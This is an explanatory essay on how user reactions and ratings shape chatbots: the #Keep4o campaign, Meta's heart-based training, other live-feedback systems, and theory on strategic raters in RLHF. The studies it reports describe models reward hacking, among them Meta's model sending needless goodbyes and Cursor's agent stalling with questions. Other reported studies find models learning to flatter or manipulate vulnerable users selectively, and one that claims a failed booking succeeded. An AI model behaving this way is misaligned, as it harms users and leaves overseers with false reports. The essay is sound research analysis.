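When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests spread within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% of all the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, 13% described depending on it for practical things such as work, and 6% did both. Another 59% fitted none of the study's categories. Among the rest, about two thirds expressed attachment.

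Some users wrote about losing GPT-4o as if they had lost a particular person. One, who had a companion called Rui, insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. One person who used it as a creative partner said losing it without notice was a huge blow to their business.

In many posts, users also objected to having no choice. Lai searched the posts for words about losing a choice and words about users' rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also mentioned rights, compared with 15% of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to mention grief or friendship. Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest about rights.

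This is plausible, but the numbers add little support. Someone who complains about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right, so some of the overlap comes from the definitions. The effect was clearest among posts with coercive words such as "forced", 52% of which mentioned rights, but there were only 31 such posts.

Jaime Banks studied the shutdown of a companion app called Soulmate and found that some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others mourned it as dead. Their response depended partly on whether they thought of the companion as portable or as part of the app. Lai argues that #Keep4o users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so moving to Claude or Gemini would be pointless and their only option was to pressure OpenAI.

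Here a user's folk theory would determine whether they leave or complain, which a company sees as quite different kinds of feedback. But people who had happily moved a companion to another service had little reason to post under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o, so the scarcity of such stories in Lai's sample may only reflect who used the hashtag.

The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and people write posts for an audience, so the percentages shouldn't be read as shares of ChatGPT's users. They also may not hold for other languages. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes this to a more interdependent sense of self in Japan. English speakers also posted more jokes and memes that were hard to classify. Without the unclassifiable posts, the shares would be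 about 91% and 56%, so jokes explain only part of the gap.

A much larger study followed in August 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that people were trying to save, sorted the posts into categories. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to changes. These were the most common ones, and a post could have two:

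| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it interacted and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

These figures are provisional. Wu has checked only how posts were sorted by reason, using five models and one human coder on 200 posts. Agreement was moderate to good for the reasons in the table. Wu has yet to check how posts were sorted by demand. In the sorting so far, 46% of posts that made a demand wanted OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that wanted access to GPT-4o.

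About a fifth of the posts with demands objected to changes in the model's behavior while it was still available. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. So a user who had chosen GPT-4o and felt that something colder had taken over could have been right. If she pressed thumbs-down on that answer, she might have been objecting to the switch rather than the wording, and a company would need a record of the switch to recognize that possibility.

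None of these studies has data on ratings. We can't tell from public posts whether the campaigners gave GPT-5 a lot of thumbs-downs, perhaps to get GPT-4o back, or whether any of them had complained about flattery in April. The people who complained in April and the people who campaigned for GPT-4o were also reacting to different versions of the model, since OpenAI never brought back the April update.

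### Did the newer models lose empathy?

Many of the campaigners thought that the newer models were cold and had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, put this to a test. They wrote 14 conversations, each with ten messages from a user in some kind of emotional difficulty, such as grief, panic attacks or a growing dependence on a chatbot. They ran every conversation five times with GPT-4o, with a reasoning model called o4-mini and with GPT-5-mini, which gave them 2,100 answers. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 in several ways. These are three of the average scores:

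| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in recognising danger and giving advice were. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that someone was in danger but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. The contrast was sharpest in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 early on, when the teenager first described the self-harm, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8.

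Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had noticed a real change but misdiagnosed it. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, partly because of the models they chose. According to OpenAI's system card, the main GPT-5 model succeeded GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and smaller versions took over only when people reached their usage limits. Keeman and Keeman used the developer API, where OpenAI offered the reasoning versions of GPT-5. The GPT-5-mini they used therefore seems to be the successor to o4-mini, not the model that #Keep4o users were complaining about.

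Keeman and Keeman may not have tested the right version of GPT-4o either, since they list the model only as GPT-4o. Wu points out that the newest dated version available to developers is from November 2024, before the two updates that Altman called too sycophantic. OpenAI also offered an undated version that followed ChatGPT more closely, but withdrew it in February 2026.

The scoring also has limits. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for differences to show. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that the models were equal, and the mental health conversations did show a small significant difference in favour of the newer models. The first author's company built the judge, a language model, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human experts. Every model was also told to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in their default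 warmth.

Users and psychologists may mean different things by empathy. The judge checked whether an answer recognised and reflected the person's feelings. A user who calls GPT-5 cold might mean that it gives fewer compliments, makes fewer jokes or doesn't take her side. OpenAI's figures show that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so people who missed being validated had noticed a real change, even if they were wrong about empathy in the clinical sense.

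Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its answers varied more. The difference for empathy was small, though (a standard deviation of 0.73, against 0.63 for GPT-5-mini), and o4-mini varied more than either, but users didn't campaign for it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation. No users took part in the study, so their explanation about memory remains a guess. A better test of the complaint would have people chat with both models without knowing which was which, then say what they missed.

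### What the campaign changed

OpenAI first responded by making GPT-4o available again to paying users, a product decision that required no training. In its January 2026 announcement of the model's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some of these users had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

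OpenAI also said that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is the closest link in its announcement between the campaign and a later model, but OpenAI didn't explain how the feedback shaped them. The company might have trained on chats or ratings from people who liked GPT-4o. Its staff might also have read the complaints and decided to reward warmer answers, much as they seem to have decided to penalise sycophancy after April. Some of the changes might not involve training, because OpenAI's examples include a choice of styles, such as Friendly, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which a company can provide through instructions to an existing model.

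Commercial pressure was probably part of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Turley warned all employees that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A campaign about warmth and falling enthusiasm for the product would both push the company in the same direction, so it's hard to know how much the campaign mattered by itself.

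Some users want validation and others want criticism, and an average rating can't resolve that difference. The style controls help because a user who chooses a candid style tells the company what she wants from every answer, which a thumbs-up doesn't do. But her choice also makes her ratings harder to reuse. If a user who has asked for a friendly assistant gives a gushing answer a thumbs-up, that is little evidence of how the default should behave. A company that trained on the rating without the setting could repeat part of its mistake from April.

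OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the decision. It argued that the newer models were now good enough and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is weak evidence of low demand, because most people use ChatGPT without paying and couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. It could also amount to 800,000 people, if the base was the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had reached in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were again in revolt, partly over the new model's colder personality. In Wu's data, posting peaked around the retirement.

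This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, and that OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models that the campaigners' feedback had supposedly shaped, from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o.

OpenAI has been using real conversations to decide what to test. For an October 2025 update, it consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-5.4 Thinking describes safety tests that represent difficult cases from users' chats, which it chose because its existing models weren't yet handling them well. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor to challenging requests, some of which came from real use.

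Those later tests cover harmful requests, not flattery. But OpenAI also used messages modelled on real traffic to measure GPT-5's sycophancy, so users can affect the tests a model has to pass even if their ratings never train it.

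## Meta's heart reaction: what users meant by it and what the model learned

OpenAI has said that it trained the April update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings, but hasn't said how much weight it gave them. Meta has published a fuller account of a similar project in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a Llama model on the heart reactions that people gave to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. The new versions got more hearts, but they also started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, because users often send a heart at the end of a conversation.

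### From a heart to a training score

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message and choose a heart, much as they can with a message from a friend. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages get one. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, so they must have drawn on about 100 million messages. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The zeros therefore include many replies that people liked but didn't react to.

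The researchers used these examples to train a reward model, P[Love], which estimates the chance that a reply will get a heart. They did little to filter the data, although they noticed a bias against refusals. People rarely send a heart when an assistant refuses a request, so P[Love] gave low scores even to some appropriate refusals.

They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, reward models scored them, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety had a weight of 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

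Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The prompts for P[Love] came from real chats, and an answer to one of them could score well if it was likely to get a heart, whether or not it was helpful.

### Why hearts and not thumbs

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test that link, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how many prompts each person sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

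Users whose share of replies marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the share marked with a thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down it was associated with 7% lower odds. For example, if 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 31.6%.

This is a correlation, and someone who came to Meta AI for company might be more likely both to send hearts and to come back. In the experiment, the aggressive version raised the share of messages with a heart by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of their staying by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't report whether more people stayed.

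P[Love] was much better at predicting hearts themselves. The researchers compared the average P[Love] score of answers from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, not trained on hearts, with the change in how often users gave each version hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, which is still high. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block the release of models that users would like less. Hearts are harder to predict for a model trained to raise the score, since it may learn to give answers that P[Love] overrates.

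### What happened in the live tests

The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected about a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
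| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the aggressive one. The intervals for both figures are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] was a poor indicator of whether an answer was factual. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

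Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts grew, so "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", the phrase in the paper's introduction, is a generous summary of how hearts increased. If the helpfulness scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. Safety got slightly worse in both new versions, but the larger weight did not make it worse than the smaller one did.

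### How saying goodbye became a way to score

Han and colleagues read the messages that had received hearts and found that many had an encouraging tone or ended a conversation on a positive note. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

Users may have sent these hearts because they were leaving, not because the assistant wrote "bye". Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a heart for 0.1% of all replies but 0.2% of those that close a conversation, whatever the assistant writes. If it says "bye" only in closing replies, messages with "bye" will get hearts at twice the usual rate, even though the word has no effect. But the model controls only what it writes, not when users leave, so training on this pattern can teach it to write goodbyes.

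P[Love] took the earlier conversation as input, so in principle it could have learned that a goodbye suits some moments better than others. But the original assistant presumably rarely said goodbye at the wrong moment, so the data would have contained few examples of users ignoring or disliking a badly timed goodbye.

Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the assistant, and the high-scoring reply says hello, adds that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user keeps sending gibberish, and the aggressive version answers each message with a goodbye. Han and colleagues found this kind of repetition only in the aggressive version, mostly when a prompt was unclear. They call it reward hacking and suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only if the answer also scores well for helpfulness.

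The extra goodbyes probably account for little of the rise in hearts. Even if they got hearts at twice the average rate, they would explain only about 7% of the aggressive version's gain. Most of the rest may come from the warmer tone.

Closing conversations sooner could also have raised the figures because Han and colleagues measured hearts per message. If one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and conversations average ten replies, the rate is 0.1%. Cutting the average to eight replies raises the rate to 0.125% without any more users sending a heart. The paper doesn't give each group's conversation lengths, so it is hard to say how much of the 28% reflects users who were more pleased.

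### What the users believed

Han and colleagues inferred what hearts meant from the messages that received them. They did not measure users' beliefs or ask anyone why they had sent a heart. A heart on a final message might mean "thanks, bye", as it often does between friends, or it might be a judgment on the whole conversation or a sign of affection for the assistant.

None of these requires a theory about how Meta trains its models. Someone who ends a chat with a heart out of politeness probably isn't trying to change later versions, so the heart wouldn't be strategic feedback. The paper mentions that user feedback is occasionally adversarial, but it doesn't say how often.

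The experiment is still the most direct evidence so far that what users mean by a button can change a model. A folk theory that influenced when people send hearts could affect a model in the same way, if it were common or held by people who react often. Few messages get a heart, so a small group of frequent senders could supply much of the positive data.

### Other products that learn from live reactions

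Chai, which lets people create and chat with AI characters, trained on users' reactions before Meta did. According to its *Strategic Round II*, it trained a reward model directly on user signals in March 2023.

A later Meta project found the same problem with a different button. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. They also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and wait for the final answer. A model trained on these ratings would therefore learn to give long answers when it should ask what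 the user meant.

Nie and colleagues also found that the predictors could be accurate without measuring the quality of the reply. Romantic role-play and image generation, for instance, attract different proportions of positive and negative ratings, so a predictor can do well based on the type of chat alone. Its predictions can also depend on how happy the user already seemed. The researchers judged the predictors unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, where the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. They kept two of them, for thumbs-up ratings and for continuing the conversation, but used them only to help rank candidate answers for the training set. Perhaps the two partly balance each other, since a goodbye might earn a thumbs-up but is unlikely to keep someone talking.

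Training on users' responses can also teach a model to ask too many questions, whereas hearts had taught Meta's model to ask too few. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in a live test, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But at one point Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

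Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because real users who want to get things done will object. This seems reasonable for code. A programmer who finds a bug will probably delete it whatever she believes about the agent's motives, so her folk theory can affect the data less than it can with a heart reaction. The argument is weaker for flattery, since people may respond well to being flattered.

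A mental-health chatbot called Ash shows how hard that can be to detect. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict user behaviour, including whether people would agree with Ash, thank it, complain about it, report an insight or come back within a few days. They could then reward any mixture of these behaviours and test the result on simulated users.

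When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only the user's agreement with Ash, they got 95% of the predicted gain in retention that a mixture of 26 signals produced. Users also expressed less distress, but their messages were 2.4 words shorter on average, and the researchers conclude that people were disclosing less, not feeling better. They treat this as a form of sycophancy. A company that measured only retention and distress could easily have mistaken it for a success.

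The researchers released a version trained on the 26-signal mixture and compared it with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. With the new version, the share of users who came back was 2.15 percentage points higher after one day and 2.60 points higher after seven. Users also expressed more insight and positive feeling, and agreed with Ash more often. The researchers did not test the agreement-only version on real users because of the risk to vulnerable people, so the finding about disclosure comes only from simulations.

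Ash's training gives a suspicious user a more direct way to influence the model than a heart does, because complaints about the assistant count against the reply before them. If the software classified "you're just agreeing with me" as a complaint, the previous reply's score would drop without the user having to press anything. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many complaints were about flattery.

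### When a model can tell users apart

Training on reactions can produce an assistant that treats users differently. Before Han and colleagues published their results, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated what happens when users reward different things in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

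In one setting, the assistant acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drug use or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the assistant for encouraging them, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while behaving properly with everyone else. It could tell them apart because the prompt included background about each user, such as whether they were gullible or independent, though the result reportedly didn't depend on telling the model that the gameable users were gullible.

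Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In another setting, the assistant learned to claim that it had booked a trip when the booking had failed. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the problem. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original.

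The simulated users were cruder than real people, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target such users, but not that any product has done so.

In a follow-up paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models of different sizes on an even mix of gameable and other users. In the therapy setting, larger models were less likely to exploit gameable users (rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). In two other settings, about risky decisions and politics, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72). There, the model had to infer from how a message was written whether the user wanted validation or had entrenched political views.

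Eshuijs and colleagues also found that most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would do this. A sycophancy benchmark did, in settings where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. Models that started out less sycophantic were less likely to exploit gameable users who asked about risky decisions.

A test environment in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) has both trusting and sceptical simulated users, and counts it as reward hacking if a model agrees more or less with users depending on how much they trust it. Its trusting users are closer than gameable users to people who have never suspected flattery.

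An invented example shows why training might favour flattering only trusting users. Suppose half of users are trusting and give a flattering answer a thumbs-up 80% of the time, while the other half are wary and do so 30% of the time. Both groups give a plain answer a thumbs-up 60% of the time. If the model can't tell the groups apart, flattery gets a thumbs-up only 55% of the time, so training favours plain answers for everyone, and the wary users' ratings protect the trusting users from flattery. If the model can tell them apart, it gets the most thumbs-ups, 70%, by flattering the trusting users and giving the wary users plain answers.

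The wary users' thumbs-downs would then no longer help more trusting users. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, not by type of user, so they could not have seen whether this was happening.

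## When raters try to steer the model: theory and a worked example

The wary users in that example gave flattery fewer thumbs-ups because they liked it less. A user who knows that ratings train the next model could instead rate answers in whatever way she thinks will get her the model she wants. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how much damage such raters could do, without using human participants.

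### How one rater can spoil the result

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that two existing methods for raters with different tastes are not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare is meant to maximize the raters' total satisfaction, and MaxMin-RLHF is meant to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater.

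Their counterexample for the first method is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that answers have two features, which we can call candour and warmth (the labels are invented):

| | Candour | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 |

One rater values only candour and the other only warmth. A is worth 0.5 to each of them, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both are honest, the method chooses A, because its total is 1 and B's is 0.75. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes candour. Her reported value for A drops to zero, so the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the method chooses B, which she prefers. A user who doesn't mind warmth, but marks down every warm answer because she wants more candour, is doing much the same thing.

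A rater can do more harm by exaggerating how much she cares. The Bradley-Terry formula treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, so she only has to vote the same way every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 honest raters each value usefulness at 1 point per unit. One answer has 10 units of usefulness. Another has none, but it has 10.1 units of bullet points, which nobody cares about, and a trace of something that a 101st rater wants. If her votes lead the system to estimate that she values bullet points at 100 points per unit, the second answer wins by 1,010 to 1,000. She gets the trace of what she wanted, and the other raters lose all 10 units of usefulness. This works because the system lets one rater claim a preference as strong as those of the other 100 combined.

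Preventing all manipulation can also greatly reduce raters' total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total, where k is the number of raters. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. Under this theorem, if a deterministic voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can gain by lying, one voter must be a dictator. A dictator has no reason to lie, and nobody else has any influence. Suppose there are 100 raters, and the dictator's favourite model is worth 1 point to her and nothing to the others. If her second choice is worth nearly 1 point to everybody, choosing her favourite gives a total of 1 when almost 100 was possible.

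### A remedy that needs devoted raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that a developer can adjust each feature of a model's answers separately, so that any amount of warmth can go with any amount of candour. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, then takes the median for each feature. A rater who dislikes warmth is already below the median, so pretending to hate it doesn't move the median. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

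Because the estimates are imperfect, raters still have a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as they make more comparisons. The loss in average satisfaction is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. (The full bound also depends on how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour.) More raters reduce the first term but increase the second, unless each rater also does much more work. If we ignore the constants, 100 raters and 10 features would require well over 100,000 comparisons per rater to make the second term small. The real loss could be much lower than this bound, but the guarantee is no use for millions of people who each press a button a few times.

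The first term also depends on a claim that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, which isn't true when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters like flattery by 0.1 points and 40% dislike it by 1 point, the average is −0.34 but the median is +0.1, however many raters there are, so the method would train the model to flatter people.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

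Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead let each rater's influence change over time. In each round, raters state how likely it is that one answer is better than another. The company then releases the model, finds out which answer its customers preferred, and updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

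Here α controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence. Because the error is squared, a rater minimizes her expected error by reporting what she believes. A rater who thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer an answer has an expected error of 0.21 if she reports 70%, but 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 100%. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. A rater who was honest about such cases would end up with roughly three times the weight of one who always exaggerated.

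Over many rounds, the system does nearly as well as if it had followed the most accurate rater from the start. Hao and Duan prove that neither simple averaging nor the median achieves this. The two papers disagree about the median because they assume different motives. Hao and Duan's raters want the system to use their own number, so under a median rule they all report the same number, whether or not they believe it. The raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper want a model they like, which is closer to the motive of someone trying to discourage flattery.

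Hao and Duan tested their method only on simulated raters, with randomly generated preferences and outcomes. The bigger problem for flattery is that their method treats customers' preferences as the truth. If most customers enjoy being flattered, a rater who objects will seem inaccurate and lose influence, even if she is right that the flattery is bad for them.

### What changes with millions of casual users

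The worst case above is a poor guide to what one ChatGPT user can do, because it involves methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately. Standard RLHF pools everyone's choices, so one user among a million has very little influence, however strongly she feels.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a more reassuring result about pooled ratings. In their model, standard RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as choosing a rater at random for each question and giving the answer that rater would pick. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, this is strategyproof, because a rater can only vote for one of two answers and gains nothing by voting for the one they like less. Raters whose choices are partly random could still gain some influence by voting more consistently.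 The result also doesn't guarantee a good model, since a strong objection from a rater in the minority counts no more than a mild preference from a rater in the majority.

Casual users are also less likely to plan their ratings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how a system combines their judgements, but companies rarely publish the weights they give to ratings. The music-player experiment suggested that people may still change how they rate because of what they believe about a button, even without a plan.

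A shared belief can matter more than clever strategy. Unrelated mistakes by a million users mostly cancel out, but if many of those users have seen the same screenshots and decided that ChatGPT flatters everyone, their ratings shift in the same direction, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect.

### Why a reward model averages over beliefs

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain, but the reward model can't account for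 this because its input doesn't include income.

A rater's folk theory is also hidden context, because the reward model's training data doesn't record whether the rater thought an answer's warmth was a trick.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if a reward model learns from every possible pair of answers equally often, it ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They also prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value, because a comparison doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one answer to the other.

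Borda count can also reward dishonest voting, which complicates the reassuring result for pooled ratings. Wojtowicz and colleagues evaluate a model on choices between two answers, but an assistant can choose from many. Suppose 40% of users rank a candid answer first, a mildly warm one second and a gushing one last. The other 60% swap the first two. The mildly warm answer beats the candid one 60% of the time and the gushing one always, so its average win rate is 80%. The candid answer's average is 70%.

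If the 40% pretend to prefer the gushing answer to the mildly warm one, the mildly warm answer's average drops to 60% and the candid answer wins. Their strategy works, but the data now include thousands of votes for gushing from people who hate it.

### One round of ratings

The effect of suspicion is easier to follow with only two equally useful answers, one of which is flattering. The numbers in this example are invented. Trusting users pick the flattering answer 65% of the time, and suspicious users pick it 40% of the time. If 20% of users are suspicious, the flattering answer wins 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its score is higher than the other answer's by the log-odds of 60%, which is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41.

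| Who rates | Flattering answer wins | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of users are suspicious | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% are suspicious | 50% | 0 |
| 20% are suspicious and rate twice as often | 57% | 0.27 |
| The same, but they always vote against flattery | 43% | −0.27 |

In the last two rows, a fifth of users supply a third of the ratings. Without the extra ratings, the flattering answer would still have won 52% of the time, even with those users always voting against it.

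The strategic users get a reward model that penalises flattery. But if they had rated honestly, they would have picked the warmer answer 40% of the time, perhaps because some of the praise was deserved. If they reject it every time, the reward model learns to penalise deserved praise too, including in answers to trusting users.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses the same log-odds measure, averaged over pairs of answers, one agreeing with a user's mistake and the other correcting it. If the reward model can fit people's choices, light training makes an assistant more sycophantic when this average is positive and less so when it is negative. The paper tested public reward models on questions in which the user had suggested or defended a wrong answer. On about 30–40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. Choosing the highest-scoring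 of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

The paper also conjectures that the bias will be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they often share the mistake in the prompt. Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Meta AI nearly always rate answers to their own prompts. Nobody has tested the conjecture yet, but if it is right, companies that replace paid raters with users may get more sycophantic reward models.

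### Later rounds: when the loop settles and when it swings

A new model can change how many people are suspicious, which changes the next set of ratings. To follow this, we need a rule for how training responds to the reward gap. In the standard theory, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also uses, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales. If the original model flatters half the time, this gives

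log-odds that the new model flatters = β × reward gap

where β is the strength of training. If β is 1, the model flatters exactly as often as raters choose flattery, as in the random-rater result. Larger values exaggerate the raters' preference.

Suppose also that 20% of users are suspicious of any assistant, and that this share rises steadily with flattery, reaching 100% for an assistant that always flatters. Each round starts from the same original model and uses only the latest ratings.

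| Round | Suspicious users (β = 2) | New model flatters | Suspicious users (β = 10) | New model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 69% | 20% | 98% |
| 2 | 75% | 42% | 99% | 2% |
| 3 | 54% | 53% | 22% | 98% |
| 4 | 62% | 49% | 98% | 2% |

With gentle training, the loop settles with 60% of users suspicious and half of answers flattering. With strong training, it keeps swinging between a model that nearly always flatters and one that hardly ever does. Near the balance point, one extra percentage point of flattery makes 0.8 points more users suspicious, which lowers the flattering answer's win rate by 0.2 points. Training then multiplies this drop by β, so the loop settles only if 0.2 × β is less than 1, which means β must be below 5.

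Most users in the stable version still distrust the assistant, so a stable result isn't necessarily a good one. A company could also stop the swings by keeping old ratings. If it trained equally on the first two rounds in the β = 10 case, the flattering answer's win rates of 60% and 40% would average about 50%, and the second model would flatter about half the time instead of 2%.

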